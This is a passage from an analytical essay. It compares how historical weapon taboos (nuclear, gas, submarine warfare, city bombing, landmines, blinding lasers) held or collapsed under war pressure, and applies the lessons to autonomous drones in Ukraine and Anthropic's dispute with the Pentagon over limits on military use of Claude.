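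The pattern from cloning and gene editing is hard to apply to superintelligence. Scientists who can edit an embryo still need a pregnancy to produce an edited baby, so a society can permit the research and condemn the birth. But a superintelligent system might be dangerous as soon as it exists. *Where are the red lines for AI?* compares such a system, kept off the internet, to dynamite with no match nearby, which people still treat as dangerous. If that is right, a taboo that applied only to releasing the system would take effect too late.

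### When the capability is what people hold sacred

The backfire effect that Atran reported over Iran's nuclear programme suggests that people can also hold a capability sacred. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians online, asking some about nuclear energy and others about nuclear weapons. It counted people as holding the programme sacred if they said Iran shouldn't stop it "no matter how great the benefits are", which only 14% said about energy and 13% about weapons.

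Participants then judged a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and surrender their facilities to the UN. Some read only those terms. Others read a version in which the UN would also pay Iran $40 billion, or one in which it would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, adding the money or the threat lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians, but it made no difference among other participants.

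Neither addition backfired in the experiment on weapons. Participants connected nuclear energy more strongly than weapons with national respect and religious duty, and many Iranian clerics had declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden. But the evidence that people revere a peaceful technology more readily than a weapon is weak. Only 75 people held the weapons sacred, and when Dehghani and colleagues compared the two experiments, the difference in the backfire effect was not statistically significant. The drop in approval for the energy deals was also only just significant. The sample was 83% male and mostly university-educated, so the 14% is not a reliable estimate for the country.

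*Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) describes how Iran's government encouraged people to treat the country's nuclear programme as sacred, though only eight of the 75 people in this pilot study did so. Officials called the programme an inalienable right. They also linked it to the nationalisation of Iran's oil half a century earlier, which foreign powers had opposed too, and so made the dispute over centrifuges part of an older story about independence.

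Leadership in AI might acquire the same status, because some of the conditions for it already exist. AI has obvious peaceful uses, governments already describe it in terms of national strength, and a foreign demand to stop would give politicians something to defy. The experts in London expected governments and companies to claim exemptions from red lines on the grounds that "winning the AI race" was in everyone's interest. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 59% of Americans called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

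But people can think something is a good reason without holding it sacred, and more people were moved by scientific progress than by competition. Being ahead in AI may also be harder to revere than a right to develop it, because every country can have that right but only one can be ahead, and a rival could overtake it next month. A country that is behind seems more likely to follow Iran's path, especially if the leading country is trying to hold it back. Researchers could test this by asking Americans and Chinese people the question that Dehghani and colleagues asked Iranians, with superintelligence in place of nuclear energy, and then adding money or sanctions to the deal.

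A sacred claim to AI would make a red line harder to negotiate even if only a minority held it. In the Iranian survey, people with sacred values were closer to the regime than other participants, so they may have had disproportionate influence. A sacred claim would also give leaders a sacred value to set against human control, which would make breaching the red line a tragic choice instead of a shameful one.

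## How earlier weapon prohibitions fared under the pressure of war

Centuries of war provide a record of which limits on weapons leaders kept when doing so put them at a disadvantage. Allison and colleagues recount that in 1139 the Second Lateran Council forbade using crossbows against Christians because the wounds were barbarous. Christian armies went on using crossbows until guns replaced them.

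Four questions help in comparing the modern cases: how useful the weapon was given the army's alternatives, whether outsiders could see a breach, whether the victim could reply with the same weapon, and how deep the revulsion was. The first three mostly concern interests, and the last concerns the taboo. The best evidence for a taboo would be a government that refused a useful weapon even though its enemy had no way to retaliate.

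### Nuclear weapons

Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) is the best-known attempt to find such evidence. Fear of retaliation can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other with nuclear weapons. It doesn't explain as well why the United States didn't use them in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, or why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them.

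Tannenwald looked at how American officials privately discussed using nuclear weapons. If only interests mattered, we would expect them to talk about targets, bomb stocks and the enemy's likely response. A taboo would also have led some of them to call the bomb wrong in itself, or to complain that other people thought so.

Both kinds of argument appear in the records of the Korean War. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, argued that the stock of atomic bombs was too small to use in Asia, that Korea offered few good targets, and that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. That November, a State Department official warned that even if an atomic strike achieved only what ordinary bombing could, its effect on world opinion would be "vastly different".

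President Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people, but a person can object to that many deaths whatever the weapon. His refusal to use a nuclear weapon on a dam on the Yalu River during the Korean War is stronger evidence of a taboo. The air force had dropped its largest conventional bomb on the dam and barely scarred it, and the air force chief of staff reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy it. But the Yalu is the border with China, so Truman may also have been afraid of widening the war.

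Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, had no such scruples. He thought nuclear weapons would be cheaper than conventional ones, and agreed with Dulles that the taboo "would have to be destroyed". In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a contingency plan in which American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts, then hit them with atomic weapons. The plan would have broken the taboos on both chemical and nuclear weapons. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried it out. Tannenwald argues that the taboo gained time by preventing a casual decision to use the bomb, but concedes that avoiding its use also took luck.

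Vietnam is a better test, because the United States lost the war. It had plenty of warheads, and ports, bridges and airfields to use them on. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said that fear of a nuclear reply from Russia or China had played very little part in the decision not to use them. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1964 that he "could not imagine a case" in which the administration would consider nuclear weapons.

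Some officials objected to using a nuclear weapon even without its special harms. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, described to State Department planners a device in which a nuclear explosion above the battlefield would propel metal projectiles, so that only conventional effects would reach the target. The planners unanimously opposed it. They also opposed a version with the explosion in the United States. Their objection seems insensitive to consequences, but they might have feared that any nuclear explosion in war would erase the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Schelling showed that people can defend such a line without any moral feeling about it.

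President Nixon seems to have had little moral feeling about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his staff planned a huge escalation in Vietnam, Operation Duck Hook, that might have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after mass protests against the war. Tannenwald sees little reason to think Nixon would have refrained if he could have used nuclear weapons in secret, as he did when he bombed Cambodia. If that is right, the taboo restrained a president who didn't share it, but only because he couldn't have hidden a nuclear strike.

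By the 1991 Gulf War, US officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush decided in advance not to use them even if Iraq used chemical weapons. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said "we just don't do things like that". When the defence secretary raised the subject, General Colin Powell answered, "Let's not even think about nukes". Powell wrote in his memoirs that he nevertheless had his staff study the option, learned that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage one armoured division in the desert, and then had the study destroyed. The United States also had overwhelming conventional forces, so it gave up little by ruling out nuclear weapons.

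### Other explanations for nuclear restraint

The simplest alternative to the taboo explanation is that nuclear weapons are rarely much use on a battlefield, and Powell's study supports it. Tannenwald replies that the taboo influenced judgements of usefulness. In Korea, generals who wanted to use the bomb found plenty of targets, while those who didn't found none. American forces were also poorly prepared for tactical nuclear war, partly because Truman had never wanted to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. This is plausible, but the influence could also run the other way, since a general who sees no good targets has less reason to want to use the bomb.

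Another explanation is that leaders fear setting a precedent for other countries. Scholars who favour this explanation call non-use a "tradition" rather than a taboo, according to CNDP's *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?* The political scientist T. V. Paul traces the tradition to the weapons' horrendous effects and the damage their use would do to a country's reputation, according to The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use*. Tannenwald found little evidence that officials worried about precedent during the Korean War, and much more that they worried about opinion. During the Vietnam War, leaders worried more about long-term consequences because they feared a war with China that might force them to use nuclear weapons first.

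Paul and Tannenwald disagree less than the two labels suggest. Using the bomb damages a country's reputation only if other people find the act abhorrent, so Paul's calculating leader is partly responding to their taboo. Tannenwald claims only that some government would probably have used nuclear weapons during the Cold War without the taboo, not that the taboo explains most of the record of non-use.

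The explanations make different predictions about newer weapons. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, consider small, accurate nuclear warheads that could destroy a single target. Leaders who have held back because nuclear war is so destructive, or because it kills civilians, would have much less reason to avoid these warheads, but accuracy shouldn't matter to leaders who find any nuclear weapon abhorrent. Goddard and Larkin also stress that leaders argue about what a norm requires. A government could present an accurate warhead as the humane choice, using the rule that protects civilians to weaken the rule against nuclear weapons.

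Russia's war in Ukraine has put the limit on nuclear use under more strain. President Putin has threatened nuclear use since 2022 to discourage Western support for Ukraine, and in November 2024 Russia expanded the conditions under which its official doctrine permits a strike. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote in November 2026 that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike. He added that Russia would be guided by an analysis of all the factors and by proportionality. A week earlier, the leaders of Russia, the United States and China had signed a declaration that nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought.

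Medvedev wrote about a nuclear strike as an option to be weighed, and apparently faced no consequences at home. That seems inconsistent with a taboo on even considering one, at least among Russian leaders. Russia still hasn't used a nuclear weapon, despite serious defeats and an enemy that has none, but it has reasons besides a taboo to hold back. Ukraine's troops are dispersed, NATO might enter the war, and China, whose help Russia needs, has spoken against nuclear use.

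### Chemical weapons

In 1899 European governments promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the French lines. German officials argued that cylinders weren't projectiles, and that the French had already used grenades filled with an irritant gas. Britain condemned the attack, then released chlorine itself five months later in retaliation. By the end of the war gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured around a million.

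The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice they had agreed only not to use them first. Italy broke the ban within about a decade, when it sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopians who had neither masks nor gas of their own.

In the Second World War, the armies fighting each other in Europe all had gas but did not use it on the battlefield. Schelling credits the simplicity of the rule "no gas". Revulsion clearly wasn't the only reason for obeying it. In July 1944, Churchill asked the chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded assessment of drenching German cities with gas, and called it absurd to consider morality. They advised that gas would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate with gas. Moral horror explains German restraint even less well, since the same regime was murdering people in gas chambers.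 Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders believed the Allies probably had them too.

The most revealing case is Japan, whose army used gas repeatedly in China, which could not retaliate, but hardly ever against American troops, whose president had threatened to reply in kind. The government, the weapon and presumably the depth of Japanese revulsion were the same in both cases, which suggests that fear of retaliation explains the restraint. The American evidence is less clear-cut. By the time Marshall proposed using gas in 1945, Japan had little ability to retaliate, so something other than fear of a Japanese reply must have helped to stop him.

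Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and added nerve agents the next year. The weapons were useful against massed, poorly protected infantry, and Iran could not respond on a similar scale. UN experts confirmed the attacks in 1984, but the governments that could have punished Iraq mostly preferred it to Iran. Iraqi officials first denied using gas and later said that Iran had started it. One Iraqi commander compared the Iranians to insects and the gas to insecticide, an extreme case of evading a taboo by no longer seeing the enemy's lives as sacred. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people, most of them civilians.

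Governments responded to this record by strengthening the ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, forbids even owning the weapons and provides for inspections. Schelling feared that one nuclear explosion in war might destroy the limit on using nuclear weapons, but the ban on gas has survived many breaches.

The war in Syria then tested whether outsiders would enforce the prohibition on chemical weapons. President Obama said in 2012 that using them there would cross a red line. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and possibly more than 1,400. Under threat of American strikes, Syria joined the convention and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Yet its forces later dropped chlorine from helicopters and used sarin again in 2017. The government denied every attack. The denials suggest that it knew nobody would accept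 a defence of the weapon, but they don't suggest that the people giving the orders shared the revulsion.

In Ukraine, the dispute is mostly about milder agents. The US government concluded in 2024 that Russian troops had used tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, to drive soldiers out of their trenches. Later that year, international inspectors confirmed tear gas in samples from the front. Russia denies using chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use tear gas as a weapon, but Allison and colleagues doubt that tear gas provokes much public aversion, because governments may legally use it on their own citizens. Soldiers driven out of a trench by the gas may then be shot, and few people will attribute their deaths to chemical weapons.

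### From pledge to breach at sea

In the First World War, submarines were subject to an old rule that warships could sink a merchant ship only after stopping it and getting its crew to safety. A submarine that obeyed had to surface, where a single hidden gun could sink it, and it had no room to take the crew aboard. Obeying the rule removed most of the submarine's military value, and Germany abandoned the rule step by step.

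In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone and said it would sink merchant ships there without warning. It called this a reprisal for the British blockade, which was cutting off food to Germany. In May a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* and killed nearly 1,200 people, including 128 Americans. Outrage in the United States persuaded Germany to restrict the attacks, partly in 1915 and more fully in 1916. So revulsion restrained Germany for a while, because it came from a powerful neutral country that Germany wanted to keep out of the war.

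The German navy then estimated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within about five months, before American troops could matter. Germany resumed unrestricted attacks on 1 February 1917, knowing that the United States would probably declare war, which it did in April. The estimate was wrong, since Britain organised convoys and held out. Germany would have done better if it had refused to decide the matter by calculation.

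People in the First World War condemned both gas and submarines as barbaric. According to a Princeton SPIA summary of a comparative study, only the attempts to ban gas succeeded afterwards, while the submarine became an accepted weapon. The summary attributes the difference partly to how governments talked about and used the two weapons. Governments reaffirmed the old rule for submarines in a 1936 protocol, which Germany joined, but they were asking navies to keep submarines without using them in the way that made them effective.

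The protocol failed almost at once. Germany told its submarines to obey it in 1939, but one sank the liner *Athenia* without warning on the first day of the war with Britain. Over the following months, the German navy withdrew the protocol's protection from ships that used their radios, sailed without lights, or carried guns. It justified these exceptions by pointing out that Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines. In August 1940, it dropped nearly all restrictions around Britain. The United States, which had gone to war in 1917 largely over such attacks, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. After the war, the judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol, but they did not base his sentence on it, partly because the American navy had done the same.

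### From pledge to breach in the air

On the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the countries at war to promise not to bomb civilians from the air. Britain, France and Germany all agreed, as long as their enemies did the same. The promise gave way in stages:

| Date | What happened | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Germany bombs Warsaw | The city is defended and refuses to surrender |
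| May 1940 | Germany bombs Rotterdam; Britain begins bombing industry in the Ruhr | Rotterdam is on the front line; Germany has already broken its promise, and the British targets are industrial |
| August–September 1940 | German bombs fall on London, apparently by mistake; Britain bombs Berlin; Germany begins mass raids on London | Each side is retaliating |
| February 1942 | Britain orders its bombers to aim mainly at civilian morale, especially that of industrial workers | Bombers can't hit smaller targets at night, and workers keep the war economy running |
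| March 1945 | American bombers burn much of Tokyo and kill perhaps 100,000 people | Workshops are scattered among the houses, and a shorter war will save American lives |

Almost every step in the bombing of cities looked small compared with the one before it. Nobody had to argue in 1939 for burning down a city, and by 1945 the people who did it could cite five years of precedents. The ability to retaliate protected soldiers from gas in the same war, but it made the bombing of cities worse. Once each side believed the other had broken the promise to spare cities, holding back no longer protected its own.

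Bombing technology also left less room for restraint than the promise required. A British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their targets had dropped their bombs within five miles of them. In 1942 Britain had to choose between bombing whole cities and hardly bombing Germany at all, and it had few other ways to attack. Wrage, in *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms*, credits precision-guided weapons for the better observance of the rules in recent wars. If he is right, air forces began to spare civilians more when they could do so without losing much military effectiveness.

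Precision also changed what people thought the rule required. *Most humane of all weapons* argues that when American air-power doctrine adopted the language of sparing civilians, it shifted attention from how many civilians die to how carefully the attacker aims. A norm can survive this way while permitting more and more. Tannenwald noticed something similar in the Gulf War, when the horror of nuclear weapons made other kinds of destruction look acceptable. The coalition avoided nuclear weapons but wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians died of disease as a result.

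### Landmines and cluster munitions

In most of these cases, governments broke a rule while claiming to respect it, or justified breaking it by saying the enemy had done so first. By contrast, Russia's neighbours have recently given up one limit openly and lawfully, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. The treaty forbids its members to make, store, transfer or use anti-personnel mines, which the victim sets off. Mines designed for vehicles remain legal.

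*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) points out that Russia, China and the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Russia's western neighbours joined anyway, starting with Lithuania in 2003 and ending with Finland and Poland in 2012. They gave up anti-personnel mines without any matching promise from the country they were most likely to fight. This carried little risk while a Russian invasion seemed unlikely, and they began to reconsider after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

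On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the greater military threat to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice on 27 June (Human Rights Watch, 2025, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*) and left six months later. Finland gave notice in July for much the same reason and left on 10 January 2026 (Ukrinform, 2026, *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty*). Poland was also due to leave early in 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

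Lithuania had already left the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Its exit, which took effect in March 2025, was unprecedented, according to an analysis on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service. The Lithuanian government argued that it needed every available means of defence and that Russia was using the weapons freely.

Critics dispute how useful the mines are. Human Rights Watch argues that the withdrawals put civilians at unnecessary risk. According to the ReliefWeb analysis, civilians made up 85% of recorded landmine casualties in 2023. The analysis suggests that the withdrawals are mainly meant to signal that governments will do anything to defend their countries. The mines would lie on the defending country's own land, so they might hurt more of its citizens than enemy soldiers.

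Parliaments debated these exits in public, and no minister seems to have been ashamed to propose them. The governments presented a choice between the risk to civilians from mines and the risk to everyone from invasion, which makes it a tragic trade-off in Tetlock's sense. But the threat alone didn't determine whether a country left, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. More than 150 other countries have also stayed.

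The norm can still make a decision harder without preventing it. The United States, which has joined neither treaty, sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and agreed to send anti-personnel mines in 2024. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, by the researchers who ran the factory survey, notes that leaders who choose such weapons often have to justify them as necessary or exceptional. Party loyalty may help them do so. Allison and colleagues mention that a plurality of Democrats came to support President Biden's decision on cluster munitions, while most Republicans opposed it.

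### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Several countries had been developing them. China had shown a portable model at an arms fair that year, and the United States cancelled a similar project shortly before the agreement. The ICRC had campaigned for the ban with the help of eye specialists, who described what sudden, incurable blindness would do to a young soldier.

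Thirty years after the ban, there is no confirmed case of an army systematically using blinding lasers. This is the most encouraging precedent for people who want to ban a weapon early, and campaigners often cite it in the negotiations on autonomous weapons. But armies gave up very little, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot them instead. The ban also allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, measure distances or disable sensors, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. The revulsion at blinding lasers was real, but no war has yet tested it by making them look like the only way to save soldiers' lives.

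### Comparing the cases

| Case | Usefulness | Could outsiders see a breach? | Could the victim reply in kind? | Revulsion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons after 1945 | Disputed | Yes | No, though an ally might | Strong and growing | Held |
| Gas between armies in Europe, 1939–45 | Modest | Yes | Yes | Strong, but not among all leaders | Held |
| Gas in Ethiopia, China, Iran and Syria | High against unprotected people | Yes, but users denied it | Hardly or not at all | Strong abroad | Broken |
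| Tear gas in Ukraine | Moderate | With difficulty | Yes | Weak | Broken |
| Unrestricted submarine warfare | Very high | Yes | Partly | Strong at first | Collapsed |
| Bombing of cities | High, leaders believed | Yes | Usually | Strong at first | Collapsed |
| Landmines near Russia | Disputed | Yes, the exits were public | Yes | Moderate | Five countries left |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Probably | Yes | Strong | Held |

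Limits seem to last when breaking them would gain little, and to fail when leaders believe the weapon could decide the war or save the country. Revulsion alone didn't save the limits on submarines or bombing. Being able to see a breach helps only if someone is willing to act on it. The United States was willing in 1915, but hardly anyone was when Iraq gassed Iranians. The ability to retaliate protected soldiers from gas, but it also led both sides to bomb cities.

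Nuclear weapons are the main exception. After 1945, the United States did not use them against enemies who couldn't retaliate in kind, while other governments used gas on such enemies. This is the strongest evidence for a taboo in the table, although disagreement over whether nuclear weapons would have been useful weakens it.

The table's eight cases are too few to settle the question. Even if each of the four questions had a yes or no answer, there would be 16 possible combinations, and the table could contain at most half of them. We also judge a weapon's usefulness and the revulsion it caused partly by what happened. If British bombers had gassed German cities in 1944 and the war had ended in a month, historians would call gas decisive and the taboo weak. The cases also aren't independent, because the memory of 1915 shaped what soldiers and politicians thought about gas in 1940.

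We can learn little from counting the times a limit held. Suppose that without a taboo a government has a 10% chance of using nuclear weapons in each serious crisis, and that a taboo halves this to 5%. The chance of avoiding nuclear use through four crises is then about 66% without the taboo and 81% with it. Four crises without nuclear use therefore favour the existence of a taboo by only 1.24 to 1. It would take 43 such crises to favour it by ten to one.

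The private discussions that Tannenwald collected matter because evidence about how leaders decided can add more than another case in which a weapon went unused. Comparisons in which most things stay the same are also useful. Japan used gas on one enemy and not on another, which favours interest as the explanation. Cohen's audience rejected a nuclear device that would have had only conventional effects on its target, which favours either a taboo or a bright line. Norway and Finland could provide a third comparison, if someone worked out why two democracies on the same border, facing the same army, reached opposite decisions about mines.

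## What military competition has done to limits on AI

Armies in Ukraine are already testing the red line that no machine may decide alone to kill a person. They have moved toward it in small steps, as air forces once did toward bombing cities. Each step solved a practical problem left by the previous one, and no government had to announce that it would let machines make that decision.

### How jamming removes the pilot

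An ordinary attack drone sends video by radio to a pilot, who picks a target and steers the drone into it. The radio link is the weak point because an enemy can jam it with noise, and will try hardest to do so around the most valuable targets. The pilot is in danger too. According to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Russia has reportedly formed a unit, Rubicon, to find and attack Ukrainian drone operators.

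Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits where they can fly. Others fly to coordinates set before launch, so they need no pilot but can't follow a moving target. Makers can also let software finish the attack. Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov* describes one such technique, pixel-lock, in which the drone fixes on part of a target and keeps tracking it when communications fail. Russia introduced machine vision with its Lancet-3 attack drone in 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated similar drones in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In these systems, a person still chooses the target and the software only steers the drone towards it.

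This works only if the link lasts until the pilot can see something to attack. If jamming cuts the link five kilometres short, the drone arrives without a selected target. The army can either accept losing the drone or let it look for a target by itself. Letting it search is a fairly small technical step, since software that can follow one truck is close to being able to recognise trucks in general, but it means a person no longer chooses what to hit.

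Speed and numbers both give armies a reason to automate drones. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers 50 metres a second, so a pilot trying to intercept it using video delayed by half a second is aiming 25 metres behind it. If every drone needs its own pilot, an army with 1,000 drones and 100 pilots can fly only 100 at once.

Russia and Ukraine have both now let drones select targets without an operator, at least in trials. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts examined Russia's V2U drone and found none of the parts an operator would need to control it. On the battlefield, the V2U has selected targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate with other drones. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report that ten small Ukrainian drones flew towards the front near Bakhmut with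 instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers, which the manufacturer confirmed in 2026, about two years later. This was a one-off test, and Ukraine's rules still prohibit full autonomy in the final stage of targeting.

If the manufacturer's account is right, a machine crossed the red line in about 2024, roughly two years before Guterres and Spoljaric warned about crossing it in August 2026, and almost nobody knew. Schelling feared the damage that one conspicuous breach could do to a bright line. After a secret breach, the public still believes the line has held, but the army has learned that the weapon works.

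Ukraine's prohibition is also under pressure at home. Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's defence minister until the summer of 2026, told the New York Times that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries which have them will be protected, razomua.media reports. An aide said he "believes in the mathematics of war". Fedorov wants to replace people with robots in the most dangerous strip of the front. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) describes two Ukrainian soldiers in Kyiv asking for a photograph with him and giving a thumbs-up. Their lives are at stake in the choice, as the lives of Marshall's soldiers were in 1945, and they have good reason to think the danger is real.

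### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people. Its operators had set the petrol station as the destination, and the drone's own software picked what to hit there. It was probably aiming for propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise from images. Kramer reported the details that August in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

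The evidence comes largely from Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war, but some of it is physical. Recovered drones had no antennas, so nobody could have steered them by radio, and each carried a small Nvidia computer, whose model Nvidia confirmed from photographs. The computer from the July attack wasn't encrypted, and investigators say its code showed which types of target the drone looked for. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

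It is debatable whether a machine decided alone to kill. Russian operators chose the city, the petrol station and the kinds of object to attack, and the software then chose one object. Defenders of the strike can say that people selected the target, while critics can say that a machine did, and neither claim is obviously wrong. The software was looking for tanks of gas rather than people, but anyone who bombs a petrol station can expect people to be there.

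Investigators can sometimes work out from the wreckage whether a drone chose its own target, which gives some hope for verification. But in future an attacker could encrypt the drone's computer or fit an antenna that does nothing. Inspecting factories wouldn't help much either, because these computers cost a few hundred dollars and Nvidia says it sells them to students and start-ups. Nvidia doesn't sell them in Russia, but resellers do.

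### The American rule

The United States has had a rule about autonomous weapons since 2012. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander might satisfy it by choosing an area, a period of time and a type of target, then launching a weapon that finds and attacks targets without further human input.

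The directive mostly regulates procedure and doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon. Senior officials must review a new autonomous weapon before the armed forces develop it and again before they use it. Some systems are exempt, including those that defend bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The wording about judgment was still the American position in November 2026, according to *'A moral red line'?* (2026), an AFP report published by Al-Monitor.

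The Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous weapons. A memo of 30 November, reported by DefenseScoop in December 2026 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), sets out plans for it to unite the department's drone efforts and begin operating by 1 October 2027. In the Korean War, the generals who wanted to use the atomic bomb were the ones who found plenty of targets for it. A command whose budget and promotions depend on autonomous weapons is likely to find uses for them too.

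### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The United States has also had an unusually public argument about whether a private company can set a stricter limit than the government does. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms let them use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon worked under those terms, cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

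That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Because American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, accepting the clause would have left the directive as the only limit on them, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

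Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The court noted that these threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to national security.

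Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving agencies that depended on them up to six months. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

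Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it had demanded an approval role in operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. In court the government backed away from the first reason. Anthropic can't access a model or switch it off once it is running on military systems.

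The second reason, dependence on a supplier's permission, is more serious. Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the red lines. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy. Still, if Michael's account is accurate, a general could reasonably object to phoning a company during a battle, even with no intention of doing anything wrong.

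### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had applied the label under two separate laws, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains. One case went to a district court in California and the other to the federal appeals court in Washington, and they reached opposite results:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Blocks the government's measures for the time being |
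| 8 April | Washington | Refuses to suspend the second label while it considers the case |
| 27 August | California | Rules that the measures were unlawful retaliation and that the first label was baseless |
| 25 September | Washington | Upholds the second label by two votes to one |

Neither court ruled on whether machines should be allowed to kill. In March the California judge, Rita Lin, wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command it "could just stop using Claude", according to Fortune (2026). In her August order, Lin repeated that the Pentagon may choose any supplier but may not punish a company for criticising it.

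The Washington court gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgment in wartime. Its April order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, set the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict. At the May hearing, two judges stressed that nobody can fully predict what an AI model will do, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. In September the majority held that it was the defence secretary's responsibility to weigh the risks of new technology.

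Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, but the petition was still pending in late November.

### Whether the refusal held

Anthropic turned down a valuable contract and kept its two limits even when the government threatened its other business. It told the court it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Someone with a sacred value behaves this way, and the company used similar language, saying that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

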